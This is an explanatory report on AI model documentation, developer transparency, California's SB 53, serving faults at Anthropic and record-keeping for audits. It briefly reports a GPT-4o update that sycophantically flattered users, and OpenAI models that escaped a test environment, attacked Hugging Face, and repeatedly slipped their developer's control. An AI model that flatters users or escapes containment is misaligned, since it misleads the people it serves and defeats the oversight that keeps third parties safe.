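Three of the eight people with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input. Nobody in the other group did. This suggests that prompts help, and that hearing about model cards in advance is not enough. But if three of the sixteen would have written about ethics with or without the tool, there would be a one in ten chance of all three being in the tool group. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using the tool until near the end of the second task, so it may not have contributed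 to that person's work.

The links to code saved effort but did not make the cards more accurate. People without the tool scrolled repeatedly through the notebook to find the relevant code, and most left the notebook's notes inconsistent with the card. Most people with the tool avoided both problems. However, the group with the tool corrected nine of the 24 planted contradictions, while the group without it corrected ten. This result matters more to an auditor, who needs the card to match the model. The 40-minute trial was too short to test whether the links would help a team keep its card accurate through a year of changes.

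Language models could further reduce the time spent writing model cards, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes one such approach. A language model could draft a plausible Limitations section in seconds, but it would have no results for different groups to include unless someone had tested the documented model on them.

### Firms, students and hobbyists

Many of the people who upload models to Hugging Face are students, academics or hobbyists with no customers or release date, and some never expect anyone to use their models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 967,002 models that were at least six months old and had files of a substantial size. Only 66,909 of them, about 7 per cent, had two or more "likes" from users. A student who uploads a course project without a Limitations section may be short of time, but not because of commercial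 pressure, and no applicant is likely to need the missing record.

Popular models tend to have longer cards. Wu and colleagues found a median length of 451 words for the most downloaded tenth of their sample and 234 for the bottom four-fifths. Good documentation may attract users, or well-staffed teams may produce both better models and better cards. Length is a poor measure of content, however. Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage between the cards of the 100 most downloaded models and those of the next 270.

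Mamirov and colleagues, like Bhat and colleagues, blame the gaps partly on pressure to release quickly, but neither group measured deadlines or budgets. Mamirov and colleagues also blame a lack of checking. Their automated system scored 50 models on how complete their documentation was, for less than $3 in total. Its criteria came partly from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford's assessment of disclosure by large developers. Hugging Face could probably afford to reject cards with empty sections, although uploaders might respond by filling those sections with boilerplate.

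Only Bhat and colleagues have directly compared model cards from firms with those from other publishers. Company cards scored highest on 11 of their 22 questions, and cards on Hugging Face generally had less information than those from companies or GitHub. Firms have staff they can pay to write documentation, and customers who may ask for it. But Bhat and colleagues found the company cards by searching the web for "model card", including by name for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and four other large developers, and ended up with just 28. Their sample left out every company that had released a model without a card, so the company scores are weaker evidence against the cost explanation than they first seem.

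## Frontier developers: release dates, testing and disclosure

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which is longer than a model card and covers the model's testing and safeguards. They can easily afford to write one, so lack of money is unlikely to be the reason if the card is late or lacks detail. The developer may have had too little time before release, wanted secrecy or faced no penalty.

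### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored these companies' disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on.

Each of 100 yes-or-no indicators is worth one point. Thirty-four concern the resources behind a model, such as training data, computing power and paid labour. Thirty concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks, and 36 concern its use after release. Some indicators also depend on timing. For example, a company earns the point for risk evaluation only if it tested for risks before release and published the results when it released the model.

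Seven companies wrote their own reports. They had four weeks and could request two more. The researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Companies could then object or supply more information, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

The Index measures publication, not record-keeping, so a low score mainly tells an auditor without legal powers how little she could check.

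The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 in 2025 is the highest the Index has recorded. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Midjourney, which sells an image generator, scored lowest that year, with 14 each. IBM earned every point for disclosing resources, while Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that companies largely choose how open to be, since the same market allows both extremes. That is plausible, but IBM may also have less to lose from disclosure. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and the companies thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about how much they use.

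Scores also depend on what researchers count. Mamirov and colleagues, who looked at newer models than the Index did, rated xAI's documentation at about 80 per cent. They gave 45 per cent of the weight to safety evaluations and severe risks, whereas a third of the Index's points concern resources.

Wan and colleagues published the 2025 edition in a journal in 2026, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

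### How much of the fall is real?

The fall of 17 points in one year does not necessarily mean that companies became less open, because most of the indicators changed. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. They deliberately made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities for which it specifically trained the model.

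The companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 21. Keeping the companies the same makes the fall much smaller:

| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55 | 49 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | 56 | 54 |

The lower two rows are averages of the companies' scores. The last row matters because a company writing its own report can include facts that the researchers could not have found. The questions were harder and the average fell only two points, so those seven companies may not have become less open on average. But IBM gained 31 points and the business software firm Writer gained 16, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29.

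Companies that answered a question in 2024 but declined to answer it in 2025 provide clearer evidence, and Wan and colleagues give several examples. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Amazon had explained how customers would learn of new versions of its Titan models and get time to switch, but it published no such procedure for its newer Nova models. Meta released a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. These examples do not show how common such reversals were.

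Expense does not explain these omissions well, since a developer can name its computing provider in two words. Amazon's change could matter most to an auditor, because a lender that used a Nova model might not know which version had handled a disputed application.

Companies mostly say that they withhold information to keep it from competitors. For 27 indicators, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected its competitive advantage. Google argued that competitors could combine figures on computing power with details of a model's design and data to work out its methods. It also mentioned practical difficulties, such as the lack of a standard way to report environmental effects. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

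Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published risk evaluations on release. Both kinds of test use staff time and computing power and are due by the same date. A tight schedule alone would not explain this gap, although some risk tests may take longer. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risks could help someone sue the company.

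### Do business customers pay for documents?

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Together with Amazon, which scored 39, they averaged 68. The seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged about 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers about 22.

Businesses that build a model into their own products take on some of its risks, so they have a reason to ask about training data and tests, while someone who wants help with an email has little use for a list of licensed data sources. IBM advertises Granite to businesses by promoting its security and governance, and contrasts it with models whose developers used pirated data.

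All four business sellers wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score, but this cannot fully explain the difference because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged only 36. The link between customers and openness is still uncertain because there are only four business sellers, and one of them scored slightly below Google. Smaller developers might also publish more because they need the attention.

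It is unknown whether buyers pay for the documents. Wan and colleagues did not collect prices, contracts or lost sales, and IBM's advertising shows only that IBM expects documents to help. By contrast, a company that refused to take part in the Index argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for a firm focused on business customers. Large customers can also ask for documents privately, and the seller then need not publish them.

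The report need not cost much. If six IBM employees worked on it for the full six weeks at $5,000 each per week, it would cost $180,000, or 1.8 per cent of what IBM spent on Granite 3 8B. The staffing figures are invented and probably too high, but they suggest a few extra contracts would cover the expense.

One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. This is rare direct evidence that staff time affected disclosure, though claiming to be busy is also a polite way to refuse. They do not name the company, but those that declined included Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

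### The releases of spring 2025

An annual index cannot show whether a document was ready when customers started using a model. Several releases in early 2025 had no safety document on the day:

| Release | Date in 2025 | Safety document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February | System card, weeks later |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Model card, 22 days later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None |
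| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | 16 April | System card, same day |
| OpenAI's update to GPT-4o | 25 April | None, but an explanation on 2 May, after OpenAI withdrew it |

Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, pointed out that Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro described it as the company's most capable model but did not mention safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the lack of a report with promises Google made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the White House commitments, Google agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations and significant limitations. Google told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

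In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quote Google as calling any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". The parts of those commitments that they quote set no deadline, which may be how Google reached that view. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers had accused the company of a breach of trust.

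Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the US think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, called the six-page card "meager". He thought that Google had either not finished its tests or decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google's statements suggest that it withheld them. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, which repeats a TechCrunch article, Google said it had already tested the model and would publish the card when the model left its experimental stage. But the experimental label does not fully explain Google's practice, because the same article noted that Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and had no card either.

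OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Its newer reasoning models did beat GPT-4.1 on many tests, but OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a safety evaluation. Kahn and Nolan observed that outsiders could not tell whether the improvements had pushed the model past OpenAI's risk thresholds. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a system card, so it could prepare one on time for models it considered important enough.

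On 11 April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Both accounts could be true, since automation helps when testers know what to look for, but outside experts need time to find problems that nobody has thought of. A published list of the tests, with dates and model versions, would help an auditor check both accounts.

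### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Two weeks after that report, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and on 2 May published *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, which described what had gone wrong.

According to OpenAI, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the measured results were good, and to announce updates more fully.

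OpenAI does not blame a budget or deadline in its account. The company had paid for a review, and some of its reviewers had noticed the problem. Adding a test for flattery would have cost very little compared with training the model. Commercial pressure may still have contributed, since a company that needs people to keep using its product has a reason to trust signs that they like it.

The evidence is weak for an auditor because nearly all of it comes from OpenAI, which wrote its account after the failure. The testers' doubts resembled the "vibe checks" that van der Maden and colleagues describe, and an outsider would need the notes to judge how clear the warning was. Updates often leave little public trace. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely revised a model's documentation, even after major changes to the model.

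### Competition, expense or secrecy?

If the expense of testing had caused the documentation gaps of spring 2025, developers would have skipped the tests that the missing documents should have reported. Google says it had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and a company of its size could write a six-page model card in a few days. If Google was telling the truth, the expense of testing cannot explain the delay in publishing the card.

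Google's delay in publishing the card, from 25 March to 16 April, makes most sense if the release date was fixed and the paperwork could wait. Trade secrecy could explain why the card was so short, but it doesn't easily explain the delay, because rivals would have learned the same facts on either date.

Competition is a likely reason for fixing the release date, but the evidence is indirect. Bankston and Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, both blamed a race to release models, though neither worked at the companies. Kahn and Nolan report that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe risks. Under the new version, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. This written policy ties OpenAI's release decisions to its rivals' behaviour, but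 it concerns acceptable risk rather than documentation. No company has admitted to holding back a system card to release a model sooner.

Companies do sometimes delay releases for testing. In *Gemini 2.5*, an announcement about later versions of the model, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations of Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before answering. Google was evidently willing to delay a product for tests it thought necessary, but publishing a model card late broke no law and carried no fine, so weak enforcement made it easy to put the release date first.

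### What California has required since January 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or a substantially modified version of one (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The report must give the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer. A company could quickly assemble most of this from its marketing material.

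Large developers, which the National Law Review describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card meets this requirement if it includes all this information. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

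The law allows developers to remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Developers of any size must keep the full version for five years. This helps auditors with legal powers, because a company can no longer withhold information as secret and then delete it. However, the rule covers only what developers removed from those documents, not all their test records.

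A repeat of Google's 22-day delay would probably break the law if the model were large enough, unless Google could show that a public preview was not a release. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would no longer be enough on its own, because the law sets a threshold for computing power and has no exception for models outperformed by the company's other products. The GPT-4o update might still fall outside the law, because large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, and flattery is far less serious than what the law defines as a catastrophe, which involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

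Penalties are modest for companies of this size. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. A developer that expected a few weeks' head start to bring in many new customers might rationally accept the fine, although bad publicity would also hurt it.

It is difficult to tell whether the law has changed what companies publish on release, because no published count seems to compare system cards from before and after January 2026. Many developers were already producing them. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic said the law would make existing voluntary practices compulsory. In 2025, Mamirov and colleagues had found extensive safety documentation for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and Google's documentation for Gemini 3 also covered safety evaluations. The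 missing cards of spring 2025 were therefore not representative of practice by the end of that year.

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had a system card. OpenAI released it in February 2026 and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for this and had relied on indirect ones.

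The Attorney General's Office would not say whether it was investigating. The Midas Project could still compare OpenAI's framework with its account of the release and point to a specific requirement, because OpenAI had published both. Nobody could do the same for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had not published a comparable account.

A duty that begins at release also does not cover what happens before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the attack triggered no disclosure rule, and OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training.

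California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development before safety. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are correct, OpenAI has records of at least some of these incidents but does not want to hand them over, so secrecy or fear of liability would explain the state's difficulty better than the cost of keeping records.

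## Serving models quickly: Anthropic's faults of August 2025

After releasing a model, a developer has to run it for millions of people who expect answers within seconds. Engineers make this affordable with shortcuts that change how the servers calculate each answer, and errors in these shortcuts can be very hard to trace. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, gives a detailed account of this, explaining why some Claude models had been giving worse answers since early August.

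### From a prompt to an answer

When a user sends a prompt, routing software picks a server for it. A company may run several groups of servers, such as one for ordinary prompts and one for very long ones, and the software spreads requests among them so that no group has a queue while another is idle.

The server then runs the model for several users at once, which engineers call batching. This is efficient because an extra user need not slow down the others. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured 845 tokens a second in total with ten simultaneous requests and 931 with eleven. The server first reads the whole prompt, then produces the answer one token at a time. New requests join the batch between these steps and finished ones leave, so the batch changes size continually (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *CoRun*).

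At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability. Anthropic's server keeps only the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of them at random. To find these tokens, the server has to sort the probabilities, which is awkward because a Claude model is too big for one chip and runs on tens of chips or more.

Anthropic uses three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each needs its own optimised code. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so its engineers have to check each change on every platform.

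### Three faults at once

| Fault | Cause | Dates in 2025 | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Routing software sent ordinary requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting on TPU servers | 25 August to 2 September | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
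| Missing tokens | New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip | 26 August to 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4; no share published |

The routing fault stayed small until 29 August, when a routine change in load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Routing was "sticky": a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few people had a run of bad answers while most noticed nothing. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's Vertex AI. An auditor who had tested Claude through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the fault.

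The second fault came from an optimisation meant to make the servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic could count misrouted requests to a fraction of a per cent, so it evidently had records of which server handled each request. It published no such figures for the other two faults, perhaps because a badly chosen word leaves no comparable trace. A log of the output shows which word the server picked, but an engineer also needs the probabilities of the candidate words to tell that it should have picked another.

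Anthropic denied lowering quality to save computing power: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Nothing in its account contradicts this, but an outsider would need the settings of each server at busy and quiet hours to check it. Although nobody intended to lower quality, efforts to serve the models faster contributed to at least two of the faults.

### How the most likely word disappeared

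The third fault involved top-k, an operation that finds the *k* most probable tokens. Anthropic used an approximate version, which is faster than the exact one because it is allowed to miss some of the least probable tokens in that group. This is normally harmless, since the server would rarely have picked them anyway. Anthropic described the performance gain as substantial but gave no figure.

The trouble began with a fault that Anthropic found in December 2024. Its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which they should always choose that token. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers because the chip handled these faster. Two parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top token could be dropped.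 Engineers added a workaround.

In August 2025, Anthropic traced the mismatch to its source. On August 26, it deployed new sampling code and removed the workaround, which its engineers thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that made the approximate top-k operation return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "located" 0.01, while other words share the remaining 0.02. If "Paris" drops out, the server draws from the remaining words, and "located" has a one-in-three chance. Losing the top token therefore does far more damage than losing a few unlikely ones.

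Engineers struggled to reproduce the fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were on.

While investigating, Anthropic found that exact top-k no longer had the "prohibitive performance penalty it once did". It switched to exact top-k, moved some other operations to 32-bit numbers and accepted what it called a minor loss of efficiency. Apparently nobody had recently checked whether the shortcut was still worth the risk. Teams can skip keeping records for the same reason, relying on an old measurement of the overhead.

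### Why detection took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August and made its first repairs on 2 September. On 9 September, Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) stated that the routing fault had affected a "small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic published the 16 per cent figure eight days later.

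Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also did not run them continuously on the live service, which it has since promised to do. Even continuous testing might not have revealed the routing fault in its first weeks. If engineers had sent 1,000 test questions through the live service in mid-August, about eight would have reached the wrong servers, and failing all eight would have lowered the score by at most 0.8 percentage points. A model that gets 80 per cent of questions right has a standard error of about 1.3 points on a test of that size, so the drop would have looked like chance variation.

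Privacy rules also slowed the work. To protect users, Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the exchanges that had gone wrong. Anthropic considered its reliance on noisy evaluations the more fundamental problem. It also failed to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the load-balancing change of the same day.

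Engineers could have made that connection without reading anyone's messages. If they had compared the rate of "thumbs down" ratings across server types, the servers for long prompts would probably have stood out. Such metadata would be much less useful for the compiler fault, because an engineer needs to see the text.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Anthropic explained another decline in quality in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026. The model had not changed, and Anthropic traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around it.

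On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "effort", which controls how long the model reasons before answering, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but responded much faster. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, which would make resuming quicker and cheaper. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude had less and less information about why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

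On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop in scores, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The evidence that pressure for speed can lower quality is stronger here than in the 2025 faults, because Anthropic gave latency as a reason for the first two changes. Anthropic again said that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is defensible if "models" excludes their settings, but the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse results in exchange for faster ones.

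LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, accused Anthropic of degrading the tool "silently" for seven weeks. The accusation is unfair about the effort setting, because Anthropic had explained that change in a message inside the product. LeadDev made a stronger complaint that developers need to know about a problem while it is happening, and that a detailed explanation arrives too late to help them. According to Fortune (2026), several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and one doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything.

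To investigate a bad answer from late March, an auditor would need the effort setting, the version of Claude Code and the standing instructions that Anthropic adds to each conversation. She would learn little from the model version, which had not changed. Anthropic has promised tools that make changes to the standing instructions easier to audit, as well as broader tests and more gradual releases.

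### Logging and checking without making people wait

A firm can write a log entry before or after it sends an answer. Writing the entry first makes the user wait a little longer but ensures that every answer sent has a record. Writing it afterwards avoids the delay, but if the system crashes between the two steps, anyone who investigates the crash will have no record of that answer.

Waiting for a log entry to be written adds little to a language model's response time. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, with 12 requests arriving each second, the median answer took 2.15 seconds. A tamper-evident entry like those in *AuditWeave* takes microseconds, and even a slow write of 20 milliseconds to a distant database would add less than 1 per cent. A sensible compromise is to record the prompt, model version and settings on arrival and add the output at the end. If the system crashes in between,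 an auditor can at least see from the incomplete entry that something is missing.

Recording only a fraction of requests saves storage and some processing, and it works well for finding widespread faults but poorly for settling disputes over individual decisions. A random sample of 500 Sonnet 4 requests from mid-August 2025 would have had a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one misrouted request, which could have been identified provided that the log included the type of server. But if a lender keeps 1 per cent of its records, there is a 99 per cent chance that a rejected applicant's record is missing.

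Checking each output before release is the only one of these methods that can stop a harmful answer from reaching anyone. It is also the slowest, because chat services normally show words as the model produces them. At 85 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes about six seconds. If the checker needs the complete text, the user waits those six seconds, plus the time for the check, before she can start reading. Checking blocks of 64 tokens would cut the initial delay to under a second, but some answers only become objectionable when read as a whole, and by then she has read the first blocks.

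LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, holds back blocks of tokens in this way, but it checks only whether a second calculation gives the same tokens, not what they mean. When it checked 2 per cent of requests, the median time for all requests rose only from 2.15 to 2.21 seconds. Gond and colleagues called the increase in latency from checking every request modest. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, adapted LLM-42 to newer software, and their figures imply that answers took between 3.4 and 4.3 times as long with every request checked as with 2 per cent. Either way, a firm has good reason to reserve such checks for outputs that matter, such as loan refusals, and skip them for others, such as birthday poems.

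### Why the same prompt gets different answers

An auditor who doubts a firm's log might want to rerun the prompt, but a language model may produce a different answer even at temperature zero, when the server does not choose tokens at random.

The same request can get different answers because of rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits of each number. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010, so the order of the additions changes the total. A server performs an enormous number of additions for each token and divides them among the parts of the chip in whatever way is fastest for the current batch. The batch depends on how many other people are using the service, so their requests can change the rounding in yours. When two tokens are nearly tied, that change can affect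 which one the model picks. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers diverge.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

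Most such differences are harmless, but not all. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16 respectively. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 188 requests in which a model had to issue a command to other software. The command changed in two of them.

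A rerun that gives a different answer does not prove that a firm falsified its log. A dishonest firm could therefore blame rounding for a discrepancy it had created.

### What a repeatable answer costs

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the basic operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 descriptions of Feynman then matched. But the server could no longer use the fastest method for each batch, and the company had not put much effort into speed. Others soon improved the speed, starting with LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang and vLLM, two free programs for running language models, now both have a repeatable mode.

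| Measured by | Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Its own additions to vLLM | 1,000 answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, then 42 after improvements |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's repeatable mode | 34% on average |
| Gond and colleagues, January 2026 | SGLang's repeatable mode | 24–36% fewer tokens a second |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | vLLM's repeatable mode | Up to 74% fewer tokens a second |
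| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 4–17% more time per token |

The rows come from different models, chips and workloads, so they do not form a clear trend. Slowing a server adds the most delay when it is busy, because requests start to queue. Gond and colleagues found that, at 18 requests a second, SGLang's repeatable mode raised the median time for an answer from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds.

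Still, the slowdown seems to have shrunk considerably. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the existing modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving. They use one conservative method for each operation, whatever the batch. Detent keeps many of the fast methods and fixes in advance the few settings that would otherwise vary with the batch. Engineers have to tune those settings to the expected traffic, and in one test the wrong settings made answers take more than four times as long.

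Some developers report even smaller slowdowns for their own systems. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8 per cent added latency on one generation of Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, claims "minimal performance overhead" but gives no overall figure.

DeepSeek wanted repeatable results for debugging and training. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also lists debugging, training and testing among the mode's uses, and in 2025 LMSYS recommended its own version mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Firms therefore have their own reasons to develop the technology, as they do to keep version histories, but they may not leave it on for customers. Gond and colleagues suspected that live services rarely used it because of the slowdown and the engineering work. If they were right, latency was the obstacle in January 2026, but Detent's results make it a weaker excuse now.

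Most audits do not require rerunning the model. If the lender saved the model's output in March, an auditor can read it in November. She needs a rerun only to check that the saved output is genuine, and there may be a cheaper way to make this check possible. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, kept the servers' ordinary fast methods and recorded the batch size at each step. With the same model, chip type and software versions, he could usually reproduce the calculation exactly.

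This adds one whole number per token. At four bytes each, a 1,000-token answer would need about four kilobytes, compared with roughly a megabyte under the *IMMACULATE* proposal. Keeping the rest of the system is harder, because the lender must be able to run the March model on the March software eight months later. If it rents the model from a developer, it depends on that developer to have kept both.

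## Records as legal exposure: Axon's drafts and OpenAI's chat logs

A firm may prefer to delete a model's saved answer, even though it takes up only a few kilobytes, because a court could ask for it. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other through a process called discovery. Prosecutors in criminal cases must also hand certain evidence to the defence. When a record is requested, staff have to find it, review it and black out private details, and its contents may then help the other side. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, openly gave this as a reason for not keeping a record.

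### How Draft One writes a police report

Axon's Draft One generates police reports from the audio, but not the video, recorded by an officer's camera. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025), the audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can choose one or more recordings, enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and dictate extra details. A variant of ChatGPT then uses this to write a narrative of roughly 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where the recording lacked something the report needs.

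The officer edits the draft, types her name under a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies the text into her department's records system or submits it through Axon's. Departments can add safeguards. One setting inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, which the officer must delete before she can submit the report. Another requires her to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words. By default, Draft One does not work for felonies or arrests, but a department can lift both restrictions.

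Suppose a report states that a man "made a threatening gesture". The software cannot detect gestures, so either the officer added the sentence or the model inferred it from what people said. If the officer testifies a year later that there was no gesture, the defence will want to know where the sentence came from. She could blame the software, and it would be hard to prove her wrong without the original draft.

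### What the logs showed

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, published an investigation of Axon's Draft One based on Axon's manuals and records from dozens of police agencies. Axon did not keep the original draft or the officer's later versions. When an officer pasted the text into another firm's records system and closed the browser tab, the draft was gone. The logs recorded that she had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words she had written.

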